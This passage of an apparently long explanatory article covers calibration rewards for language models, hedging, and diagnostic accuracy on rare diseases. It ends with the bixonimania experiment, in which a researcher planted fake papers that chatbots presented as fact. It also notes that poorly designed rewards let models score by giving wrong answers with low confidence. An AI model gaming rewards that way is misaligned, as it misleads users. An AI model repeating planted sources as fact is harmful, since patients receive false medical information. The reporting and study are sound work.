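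*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects the Brier reward to OpenAI's proposed confidence targets. It multiplies OpenAI's scores at each target t by 1 − t to keep them bounded, so a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. A model with confidence q should answer at every target below q and decline at the rest. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, a right answer then scores q − q²/2 and a wrong one scores −q²/2, half their scores under the Brier reward. A developer can therefore train for every target at once, without the instability of picking targets at random.

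These rewards can also reduce accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models trained with poorly designed rewards became less accurate than models trained for accuracy alone, mainly on harder questions. On those questions, a model can sometimes get a tolerable reward more easily by giving a wrong answer with low confidence than by finding the right one. Some of the better designs still left models relatively overconfident, and others left them relatively underconfident. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the confidence a model states during its thinking as well as the confidence it gives for its final answer.

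This kind of training could explain why Gemini 4 Carbon so rarely gives wrong answers, but the leaderboard has no information about how Google trained it.

### Hedging in longer answers

A chatbot that describes a disease doesn't usually attach a percentage to each claim, but it can hedge the uncertain ones. The 2024 paper *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* found that models of that period mostly answered decisively even when their repeated answers disagreed. Its tests used short questions, so they are only indirect evidence about a description with 30 claims, and the models it tested are now old.

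Benchmarks with short answers give developers little reason to improve this. In one example from AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. In the sample reply, the model admits it doesn't know but suggests it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader has to treat the reply as a refusal, which scores 0, while "Carl Ginet" alone would earn a full point. Yet in a long answer, this kind of reply would help the reader, because it offers names to look up and makes clear that they need checking.

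The Brier reward doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it is calculated from one grade and one confidence figure. To use it on a long description, a developer would have to split the text into claims and grade each one. That takes a lot of work in the specialist subjects where hedging matters most.

### Whether confidence falls on obscure subjects

A model could be overconfident about obscure subjects even if its average confidence is right, as the birth-date study by Chen and colleagues showed for people with few links on Wikipedia. The closest thing to a broader test is *Popular but Wrong*, which asked six models to name film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. The largest open model had 32 billion parameters. The paper measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and a subject's popularity as the number of Wikipedia language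 editions that cover it.

Confidence tended to be slightly lower for less popular subjects, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.26 after the researchers adjusted for the popularity of the answer and for how often the subject and answer appear in the same documents. For films and songs, confidence was more closely related to how often the two appeared together, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.61. The adjustment probably understates the effect of obscurity, because an obscure subject appears alongside few other names.

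Models were also more confident in a wrong director or performer when that name often appeared alongside the title. A film's producer, for example, may appear with its title as often as the director does. Larger Qwen2.5 models were no less prone to this misplaced confidence. The pattern didn't hold for questions about basketball players, whose names rarely appear with any city. For these, ChatGPT repeatedly gave the same few well-known cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct.

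The models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 76.5%. When the researchers combined confidence with the popularity measures, this fell to 25.4%, and the expected calibration error fell from 35.6 to 5.0 points. Some of that improvement may come simply from refitting the confidence figures, but it suggests that the confidence of these fairly small or old models doesn't fall enough when a subject is less familiar.

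The main benchmarks don't settle how well current commercial models perform on subjects with little training text. AA-Omniscience reports results by field, and a field such as health includes both asthma and disorders with a handful of known patients. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of stored knowledge, but it uses only questions that many users care about and whose answers Wikipedia supports. The test keeps only questions that models found challenging, but a question about a popular subject can be hard even when plenty has been written about that subject.

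Outside researchers could start with the 600 questions that Jackson and colleagues published from the original AA-Omniscience. They could rank the questions by their subjects' page views, split them into five groups of 120, and compare how often a model is wrong and how often it declines in each group. Each percentage would have a margin of error of up to 9 points, so the comparison could detect a large difference but not a modest one.

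## Tests on rare diseases

A disease's prevalence can be a poor guide to how much training text covers it. This can limit the use of rare diseases to test how models handle subjects with little training text, even though databases record how common many of these diseases are. Progeria, which makes children seem to age very early, affects an estimated few hundred living children, yet textbooks, newspapers and documentaries have described it many times. Triple X syndrome, in which a girl has an extra X chromosome, occurs in about 1 in 1,000 girls, but most never receive a diagnosis and far fewer people have heard of it than of progeria.

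If researchers group diseases only by prevalence, each group will probably contain both well-documented and barely documented diseases. This mix could hide the effect of text coverage on accuracy, or make it look like an effect of prevalence.

### Diagnosing 2,000 patients

Jiang and colleagues tested models on 2,000 records from Phenopacket Store, a public collection of previously published cases. Each record gives a patient's confirmed diagnosis and lists their findings, such as seizures or short stature, in a standard vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology. The researchers gave the models only the findings and asked for five possible diseases in order of likelihood, with a confidence for each. Software then matched the disease names to entries in OMIM, a catalogue of inherited diseases.

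Jiang and colleagues took prevalence figures from Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, and less rare if it affects at least that many. Orphanet gives no prevalence for more than half of the 780 diseases in the collection, so they analysed those separately. The table shows top-1 accuracy for some of the systems.

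| System | Less-rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro without thinking | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with thinking | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Phenotype-overlap program | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser (ranks genes, not diseases) | 21.2% | 13.3% |

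Seven of the eight small open models got 33% to 41% of the less-rare cases right, but none got more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones right. Extra medical training didn't reliably help. OpenBioLLM-8B, which adds such training to Llama, scored 3.6% on ultra-rare diseases, compared with 4.6% for Llama itself.

The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far better, though thinking helped it less than it first appears. With thinking, it gave no usable answer for 90 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and those 90 were harder than average. On the 849 cases it answered both with and without thinking, thinking added only 1.9 points.

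Accuracy also fell within the ultra-rare group. Qwen2.5-VL 32B was right for 45.8% of patients whose disease affects 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% at 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% below 1 in a million. The name-matching software may have exaggerated the fall a little. In a check, it recognized 39.6% of alternative names for ultra-rare diseases and 49.9% for less-rare ones. That difference is far too small to explain a drop in accuracy from about 40% to under 5%.

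### A few famous diseases

Much of the fall comes from the uneven number of patients per disease. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known disorder that causes skin patches and tumours along the nerves, accounts for 405 of the 1,167 less-rare cases in the full collection. Five diseases account for 60% of these cases. A model that identifies these five can score well on the whole group even if it does poorly on the other 76.

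When Jiang and colleagues counted each disease equally instead of each patient, the small models' accuracy on less-rare diseases dropped from about 40% to about 10%. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases was between 1.3% and 4.9%. The models were therefore about two to six times as accurate on less-rare diseases, compared with roughly 9 to 25 times when each patient counts equally. The smaller ratio is a better estimate for diseases picked at random from each group, since the larger one describes this collection of patients, in which neurofibromatosis is very common.

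### Trying to separate prevalence from text coverage

Jiang and colleagues couldn't count training documents, so they used the number of patients with each disease in Phenopacket Store as a stand-in. A disease with many published cases has usually received more attention from researchers. If this attention explained the gap in accuracy, the gap would be smaller when they compared diseases with similar numbers of cases.

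Adjusting for the number of cases per disease hardly changed the gap. Accuracy was on average 15.1 percentage points higher for less-rare diseases than for ultra-rare ones, compared with 15.9 points before the adjustment. When 13 less-rare diseases were paired with ultra-rare diseases that had similar numbers of cases, the gap was 16.9 points. All seven models in this analysis were more accurate on the less-rare diseases. These gaps are larger than the small models' average accuracy of about 10% on less-rare diseases, so the analysis and that average can't cover exactly the same models and diseases.

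This is weaker evidence for an effect of prevalence than it first appears. With 13 pairs, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more. The number of curated cases is also a crude stand-in for the amount of training text, because a disease with five cases might have thousands of web pages written by charities, hospitals and newspapers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that their results limit how much could be explained by training text, but don't establish a separate effect of prevalence.

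They also describe a conflicting result from RareArena, a 2026 benchmark built from published case reports. Its developers found that accuracy did not decline with prevalence, and attributed the differences between diseases to how often PubMed, a database of medical research, mentions them. Every disease in RareArena has at least one case report, so the benchmark leaves out the diseases with the least text. But its result is what one would expect if text coverage matters more than prevalence.

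Prevalence could also affect diagnosis for a reason unrelated to training text. If a patient's findings fit two diseases equally well, a sensible doctor puts the more common one first. A model that does the same will lose points on this benchmark, where nearly half the patients have an ultra-rare disease. This is probably a minor part of the explanation. If the small models had just preferred the more common of two good candidates, the right disease should often have appeared lower in their lists, but their lists of five included it in only 2% to 8% of ultra-rare cases.

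Most of their errors were also far from the correct diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues checked whether Qwen2.5-VL 7B's wrong first answers on ultra-rare cases shared a gene, disorder group or diagnostic category with the real disease. About 87% shared none of these.

### Programs that match findings to disease profiles

Some of the ultra-rare cases could be diagnosed from the findings alone. Jiang and colleagues wrote a program that uses no language model and compares a patient's findings with the recorded profile of each of 8,553 diseases. It gives more weight to findings that occur in few diseases, so an unusual bone defect counts for more than a seizure. The program ranked the right disease first for 25.6% of ultra-rare patients, several times the rate of the small models. It also did better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

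Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the small models failed to use information in front of them, not that they lacked exposure to the diseases. However, the program can look up each disease's profile, while a model has to have learned it. The comparison shows that the findings are informative to a system that has the profiles, but not that Llama or Mistral had learned those profiles and failed to use them.

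The program also had an unfair advantage because some disease profiles came from the same publications as the patients, so it was partly matching patients with descriptions of themselves. It originally got 49.4% of ultra-rare cases right. Accuracy fell to 25.6% when Jiang and colleagues removed findings that only the patient's own publication supported, and to 5.2% when they removed every finding that this publication supported, even if others did too. The true figure is probably between 5.2% and 25.6%. On 243 ultra-rare cases from three outside collections, the program got 23.0% right, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 53.8% across the collections.

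The language models may have benefited from the same publications, which could be in their training text and which nobody could remove. So neither side of the comparison is free of leakage.

Exomiser, a program that clinicians use, ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. It normally also analyses the patient's DNA but had no DNA data in this test, so the result is weak evidence of its usual performance.

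Both the models and the overlap program depended on thorough records. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the most distinctive 30% of each patient's findings, accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell from 25.6% to 16.6% for the program and from 18.6% to 5.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without thinking. This test is deliberately harsh. But doctors often miss findings before they know what they are looking for, whereas the experts who compiled these records already knew the diagnosis.

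### Confidence on ultra-rare cases

A model that does badly on ultra-rare diseases would be less dangerous if its stated confidence fell with its accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL 32B, expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from 42 points on less-rare diseases to 73 on ultra-rare ones. Accuracy fell by 36 points between the two groups. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence fell only from roughly 83% to 77%.

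The same model's stated confidence was nevertheless a good guide to which of its answers were right. On ultra-rare cases, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is barely better than chance. Qwen's token probabilities on these cases tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones (an AUROC of 0.36).

Qwen's confidence ranked its answers about ultra-rare diseases well, but its most confident answers were still usually wrong. Of the 16% in which it was most confident, only 16% were right. Even if this group had included all its right answers, only 27% of the group would have been right. Llama did worse, because it gave its top confidence level to 92% of its answers, and only 5% of those were right.

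Stated confidence was more useful in the DeepSeek models. Of the most confident tenth of their answers on ultra-rare diseases, 69% to 79% were right, depending on the version. But those figures were calculated by breaking ties in the model's favour. When Jiang and colleagues broke ties at random, only one of the three DeepSeek configurations still reached their 50% target.

For programs that score every disease, Jiang and colleagues found a better signal than the top score, which was the gap between the top two scores. A patient with many recorded findings tends to get a high score for every disease, including the wrong ones. If b is this shared part of the score, and r₁ and r₂ are the parts specific to the two leading diseases, then

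gap = (b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂

The gap between a patient's two highest disease scores can be more informative than the top score. Scores of 15 and 9 give much more reason to prefer one disease than scores of 50 and 49 do. Among the tenth of ultra-rare patients with the largest gaps, the overlap program was right for 81.0%, compared with 45.8% for the tenth with the highest top scores. Exomiser was right for 29.0% of the tenth with the largest gaps.

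The 81% figure depends on the milder correction for leakage and falls to 12.3% with the strict one. Using the gap to judge confidence also disadvantages patients with short records. In a sample of 217 patients with one or two recorded findings, none had a gap large enough to count as confident. Yet the program's answers were correct for 19.4% of them, close to its 24.0% accuracy for patients with eight to eleven findings.

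Subtracting the shared part also removes information that can indicate whether any candidate fits at all. If every disease scores poorly, the right one may be missing from the database, but a large gap between two poor candidates doesn't show this. Jiang and colleagues confirmed the problem in tests on scientific abstracts and medical terms, where they could deliberately remove the right answer.

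### Describing 10,892 diseases

In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the names of all 10,892 diseases in Orphanet and asked them to list each disease's main features and causal genes. They compared the answers with lists that experts had compiled for Orphanet and OMIM.

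The overlap between a model's list of features and the experts' list is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If a model lists 15 features, the experts list 20 and three are the same, the overlap is 3 ÷ 32, or 0.09. The median overlap was below 0.10 for every model. Restricting the comparison to features that Orphanet calls frequent raised Claude's median to only 0.11.

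A second measure gave partial credit for related terms, such as "seizure" where the experts had written "absence seizure". The credit depends on how specific the closest shared category is, which Groza and colleagues calculated as

information content = −ln(diseases with the term ÷ all diseases)

A term that applies to one disease in ten has a value of 2.3, and a term that applies to one in a thousand has a value of 6.9. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity was about 0.55 for the two commercial models and 0.40 for the four open ones. Small open models often listed very general features that occur in many disorders, such as intellectual disability.

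The models did better on genes than on symptoms. Claude named a median of 64% of the genes on the experts' lists and GPT-4o 61%, compared with 35% to 50% for the open models. All six also added genes that weren't on the lists. Groza and colleagues think genes are easier because each has one standard symbol, while doctors describe the same symptom in many different ways.

Some of the extra claims were true. Groza and colleagues checked 130 features that the commercial models had proposed in parts of the body not covered by Orphanet's entry for the disease. Published evidence supported 42%, OMIM already listed 27%, and about 31% were wrong. The overlap scores therefore understate how much of the models' output was accurate, though these 130 features aren't representative of everything the models wrote.

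Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the scores and prevalence. Leydig cell hypoplasia, an ultra-rare disorder of sexual development, scored about as well as tuberous sclerosis, which is much more common. They conclude that their results refute the idea that models merely reflect how often a disease appears on the web.

That conclusion goes too far, because Groza and colleagues compared the scores with how many people have each disease, not how many documents describe it. Another of their results suggests that coverage does matter. The models' answers were consistently closer to the experts' lists for diseases in both reference collections than for those only in Orphanet. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the training text.

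### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that Groza and colleagues gave models a disease and asked for its features, while Jiang and colleagues asked them to name the disease from its features. Medical articles usually name the disease first and then describe it. Diagnosis reverses that order, and models often do worse on questions that reverse the order of the text.

An experiment by Groza and colleagues supports this explanation. LIRICAL is a program that diagnoses patients by comparing them with disease profiles, and they replaced its standard expert profiles with the models' lists. Across about 8,000 patients, the program did as well with Claude's lists as with Orphanet's, though less well than with the standard profiles. But when they asked the models to diagnose the same patients directly, the share of patients whose disease appeared in the first ten answers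 rarely exceeded 10%. Claude's lists evidently contained useful information about diseases that Claude couldn't diagnose directly.

The two studies also scored answers differently. A diagnosis is either right or wrong and often depends on one or two distinctive findings, while a similarity score averages over a whole list. If a model has learned that a disorder causes seizures, short stature and developmental delay, but not the unusual hair that distinguishes it from 50 similar disorders, its description would score fairly well but its diagnosis would probably be wrong. If the gaps in what models have learned about ultra-rare diseases are mainly in these distinctive features, prevalence could strongly affect diagnostic accuracy but barely affect similarity scores.

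When the typical overlap is below 0.10 for diseases in general, it can't fall much further for the rarest ones, which leaves little room for a correlation. Partial credit for general features could also narrow the differences on the second measure.

The overlap score may penalise answers about well-studied diseases, because experts have compiled longer lists of features for some diseases than for others. The median list in Orphanet has 15 features and the longest has 186. If the experts list 100 features and a model gives 15, all correct, the overlap is 0.15. A model that gives 15 features for a disease with 15 on record, and gets only four right, also scores 0.15. This effect could offset some of the advantage that models have on diseases with plenty of text.

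Groza and colleagues counted each disease once, so neurofibromatosis type 1 had no more influence than any other disease. It is therefore fairer to compare their result with Jiang and colleagues' smaller, per-disease gap. The results still disagree, because Jiang and colleagues found a gap of two to six times in diagnosis, while Groza and colleagues found no visible gap in description. Differences in the direction and scoring of the tasks could plausibly explain this. To find out, researchers would need to give the same models both tasks on the same diseases and count how many documents describe each disease.

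### Teaching cases and hospital cases

Models can do better on rare diseases than on common ones. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 720 radiology cases. Half were English teaching cases from a public website, and half were routine cases from a Chinese hospital that had never released them. Rare diseases made up 46% of the teaching cases but 9% of the hospital cases.

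Each model named five diagnoses. Two radiologists gave each diagnosis up to 3 points for how complete it was, multiplied by a weight that fell from 1 for first place to 0.2 for fifth, and the best product became the score. A complete diagnosis in second place therefore scored 2.4. These are the average scores of two of the models when they saw only the patient's history:

| Model | Teaching, common | Teaching, rare | Hospital, common | Hospital, rare |
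|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases, but seven did better on common diseases in the hospital cases. With images added, all ten did better on rare diseases in the teaching cases, and five did in the hospital cases.

The teaching cases had been online for years, so models may have seen some of them in training, a possibility Wu and colleagues mention but can't confirm. Teachers also tend to choose typical cases of rare diseases and may choose unusual cases of common ones, which would make the rare diseases easier to recognise. The hospital results are uncertain because only 31 of those cases were rare, and the two halves used different national lists to define rarity. All the scores were also low. Still, the results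 don't fit easily with a simple rule that rarer diseases get worse answers.

A smaller study, *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026), tested four Chinese models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Each model suggested three diagnoses from the patient's history, then gave a final answer after receiving examination and test results.

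Accuracy on COPD was between 82% and 93% at every stage. On relapsing polychondritis, the extra results raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 9 of 28 cases to 20, and Doubao 1.5's from 10 to 22. Both models had evidently learned enough about the rare disease to recognise it, but needed more evidence than for COPD.

Rarity isn't the only possible reason the models did worse on relapsing polychondritis than on COPD. COPD mainly affects the lungs and has clear diagnostic criteria, whereas relapsing polychondritis can affect the ears, nose, airways, eyes and joints, and doctors often miss it too. The models' errors on it often came from ignoring negative findings, such as a normal test result that ruled out the diagnosis they proposed. Wang and colleagues tested only one common disease and one rare one, so they can't separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity.

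### Pooling the published studies

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. The pooled top-1 accuracy was 43.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35.1% to 51.6%. Language models alone averaged 35.4%, and systems with additions such as retrieval or specialised training averaged 52.5%.

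The results behind these averages differ greatly. The review's measure of inconsistency, I², was 99.6%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between results. The choice of benchmark affected results more than the choice of model. The review defines "ultra-rare" as affecting fewer than 1 in a million people, a stricter definition than Jiang and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Ultra-rare share of diseases | Cases per disease | Top-1 accuracy of models alone |
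|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 3.7 | 14.6–46.0% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16.2–19.7% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7.2–8.5 | 15.4–23.6% |

Accuracy was generally lower on benchmarks with more ultra-rare diseases, but MAC Medline is an exception. Its share of ultra-rare diseases is almost the same as RareBench's, yet its scores are much closer to those on Phenopacket Store. Nearly every case in MAC Medline involves a different disease, whereas RareBench often includes several patients with the same one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that repeated and well-described diseases make a benchmark easier. Their prevalence figures are approximate because they could match only 49% of the diseases in Phenopacket Store to Orphanet.

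One study in the review provides more direct evidence that exposure matters. Researchers gave a small Llama model further training on particular diseases, then tested the resulting system, MINT, on new patients. It diagnosed 47.6% of patients whose diseases were included in that training, but only 7.0% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and training on patient records is different from reading about a disease during pretraining. But the gap of about 41 points is slightly larger than any gap between less-rare and ultra-rare diseases among the systems Jiang and colleagues tested.

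Most benchmarks use cases that somebody chose to publish. MIMIC-RD, an exception in the review, draws on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the right diagnosis first in 19.3% of the benchmark's 145 cases. Accuracy was similar on Phenopacket Store, so low accuracy doesn't seem to be limited to published cases. However, Nguyen and colleagues rated the way MIMIC-RD defined its patients' diseases as a likely source of bias.

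All 19 results were judged to be at high risk of bias, though one serious problem was enough for that rating. The most common problem, found in 18 of the 19, was that the test cases might have been in the models' training text. This would tend to inflate accuracy, so the 43.3% accuracy figure is more likely too high than too low for patients whose cases have not been published. None of the studies followed new patients to find out whether the systems led to faster diagnosis.

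Grading can also change the results considerably. One study in the review found that GPT-4o's first diagnosis was right for 19.9% of 4,917 patients from Phenopacket Store. Groza and colleagues used the same collection and found that models rarely scored above 10%, even when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the first ten counted. They accepted only exact matches with the disease subtype for their main figure, and scores rose when they also accepted the broader disease group.

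### Judging a detailed answer about a rare disease

Describing a named disease is easier for a language model than diagnosing one from a list of symptoms, so a patient who asks a chatbot about an existing diagnosis is in a better position than someone who asks it for a diagnosis. But the parts of the description that are most likely to be right are often the least informative. A statement that a disorder causes developmental delay is probably true because so many disorders do. The gene, the drug or the feature that distinguishes the disorder from similar ones needs checking. Even the better models in Groza and colleagues' test typically missed more than a third of the known genes and added others. Newer models may do better, but a longer list of features doesn't show that a particular model does.

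The amount written about a disease is a better guide than its prevalence to how carefully a patient should check an answer. A patient can estimate this by, for example, searching PubMed or looking for a detailed expert review. An answer about a famous disease with 300 known patients may be more reliable than one about an obscure disease with 30,000.

Clinicians who use a model for diagnosis shouldn't treat a disease's absence from its list as evidence against that disease. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with thinking omitted the correct disease from its five suggestions for 73% of the patients with ultra-rare diseases. A model's high stated confidence is useful only if someone has checked that model on ultra-rare cases, because high confidence was informative in some models and nearly worthless in others.

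Prevalence matters when a model suggests an ultra-rare disease. Nearly all of these benchmarks contain only patients with rare diseases, so they don't measure how often a model wrongly suggests one to people who don't have any. Suppose a disease affects 5 in a million people, and a model names it first for 22% of those who have it and for 1 in 100,000 of those who don't. Among a million people, it would name the disease correctly about once and wrongly about ten times. In a specialist clinic where 1 in 1,000 patients has the disease, the same rates would give about 220 correct suggestions and 10 wrong ones per million patients. The rate of wrong suggestions would probably be higher in the clinic, because more of the patients would have similar symptoms. Even so, the same detailed explanation could deserve far more weight there than when a member of the public has typed in a few symptoms at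 home.

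## When the assistant searches for sources

Most of the models in the rare-disease tests had to answer from what they learned in training. A chatbot that can search can instead look for documents about the disease and base its answer on them, which researchers call retrieval. Retrieval should help most with subjects that training text barely covers, because one good review article can supply a gene or a dose that the model never learned.

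*Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering* (2024) divides a retrieval system into a collection of documents, a retriever that picks passages relevant to the question, and the language model. The system adds those passages to the prompt, and the model answers from the longer text. The paper introduces ReCOP, a collection devoted to rare diseases, because PubMed, Wikipedia and other collections used for medical retrieval did not cover these diseases comprehensively.

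When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the paragraph containing the answer, it no longer did worse on obscure subjects. A real search won't always find that paragraph. The collection being searched may contain nothing useful, or the retriever may miss an article that uses a different name for a disease than the query does. The model may also misread the passage or ignore it.

### How much search can add

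Suppose a search finds a useful document for a share f of questions. The model is right with probability a when it has such a document and b when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is then

accuracy with search = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Here are some invented figures for two diseases:

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without search | 88% | 10% |
| Searches that find a useful document (f) | 95% | 50% |
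| Accuracy with a useful document (a) | 92% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the search fails (b) | 88% | 10% |
| Accuracy with search | 92% | 45% |

Search adds 35 points for the rare disease and only about 4 for the common one, even though it fails far more often for the rare one. But a failed search can lower accuracy, for example by returning articles about a similar disorder. If the search found a useful document for only 5% of questions about the rare disease, and misleading articles cut b to 4%, accuracy with search would be about 8%, which is lower than without it.

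*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten sets of biomedical questions, using four retrieval methods and four document collections. Earlier work had reported substantial gains for large medical models, but here retrieval added only 1 to 2 points, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of retriever. The models may have already learned many of the answers, in which case the gain on rare diseases could be larger than the average.

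The models may also have made poor use of the documents. Mazor and Hope (2026), in *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*, studied models that interpret both images and text. Their retrieval method did significantly better than standard retrieval on cases that were hard for every model, but they still found gaps in the models' ability to use what the search returned.

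Gains on rare diseases can be much larger. In 2026, an independent researcher tested a system that searched Orphanet's disease entries and case reports from PubMed. It ranked the right disease first in 54.3% of 70 ultra-rare cases, compared with 38.6% for the language model alone. Search never turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the remaining errors occurred most often because it hadn't found the right material. The test was small, and its cases may have been easier than the ultra-rare cases of Jiang and colleagues, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro without search ranked the right disease first in only 22.4%, compared with the 38.6% here.

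The pooled results of Nguyen and colleagues also favoured systems with additions, but some of those systems had specialised training, with or without retrieval. Newer systems are just as hard to compare. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) introduces DeepRare, which can take a doctor's written description, a standard list of findings and genetic test results. If DeepRare beats a chatbot that sees only the symptoms, some of the advantage may come from the genetic data.

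Medical guidelines are an obvious source for a common disease, but they may not cover an unusual case. The assistant may then have to rely on a few case reports or preprints, and its answer can be no better than those sources. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a retrieval benchmark for clinical questions about such cases.

### The invention of bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted a few documents about it online. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she wanted to show her students how information gets into language models and comes out again.

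Her team began with blog posts on the website Medium in March 2024. They then submitted two fake papers to Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed, and the site posted them on April 26 and May 6. The lead author was an invented person, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name roughly means "the lying loser".

*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, claims that a program can detect the disease with 92% accuracy and calls this impressive because "this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Both papers acknowledge funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation.

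Other clues require background knowledge. Both papers give blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. The trial also refers to Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI.

The chatbots began describing bixonimania before either paper was online. According to The Star's *Bixonimania*, Microsoft's Copilot described it as a rare disease on April 13, 2024. On April 27, Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting in *Nature*, Google's Gemini attributed the condition to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms might be bixonimania.

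Some of the prompts named the disease, and others gave the chatbot the invented cause by asking about eyelids discoloured by blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only pink eyelids, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the usual causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses.

The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In one sentence, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second fake paper. *Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026. According to the notice, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Retraction* (2026), the journal acted because of three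 irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and the three researchers disagree with the decision.

On April 7, 2026, *Nature* published Chris Stokel-Walker's report on the experiment. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the second paper, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), which it now lists under the title *Withdrawn*.

Some answers had changed by March 2026. ChatGPT described bixonimania as probably a made-up or fringe disease, while Perplexity described it as an emerging one, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. Google said the earlier answers came from older models, Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports.

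### How two papers can fill a whole answer

A chatbot usually describes a disease under a few standard headings, and the two fake papers contain material for nearly all of them:

| Part of the answer | What the fake papers supply |
|---|---|
| Definition | A rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink |
| Cause | Prolonged exposure to blue light |
| Prevalence | About 1 in 90,000 people |
| Similar conditions | Conjunctivitis |
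| Treatment | Glasses that filter blue light, with most patients free of symptoms in two weeks |
| Evidence | A randomised trial in which pigmentation rose by 15% |

A model with these papers in its prompt could write a detailed answer without adding any facts of its own. There was almost nothing else to find about bixonimania, whereas two absurd papers about asthma would be vastly outnumbered by sound ones.

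Relying on retrieved documents is useful when they are accurate. Two careful case reports could give a chatbot most of what it needs to describe a real disease it never learned about. But an answer based on inaccurate documents would be just as fluent and detailed, so a reader would have difficulty telling the two apart.

The retriever may also have left out the most obvious warnings. Neither paper's abstract mentions that the work is invented, and the phrase "made up" appears only further down. The model may have received only the abstract, without that disclosure, or it may have received the whole paper and still described the disease as real. These failures need different remedies, and it isn't clear from the published chatbot answers which one occurred.

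Style may also have contributed. According to Qazinform, Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School told reporters that models are more likely to expand on false information when it looks like formal medical writing.

### Whether search or training supplied the answers

The dates suggest that at least two of the answers came from search. Copilot described bixonimania four weeks after the first blog post. Developers normally finish collecting a model's training text months before they release the model, so Copilot is very unlikely to have learned of the posts through training. Perplexity gave the figure of 1 in 90,000 one day after Preprints.org posted the paper that contains it. The first blog post, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", may also have included the figure, but it was only six weeks old at the time.

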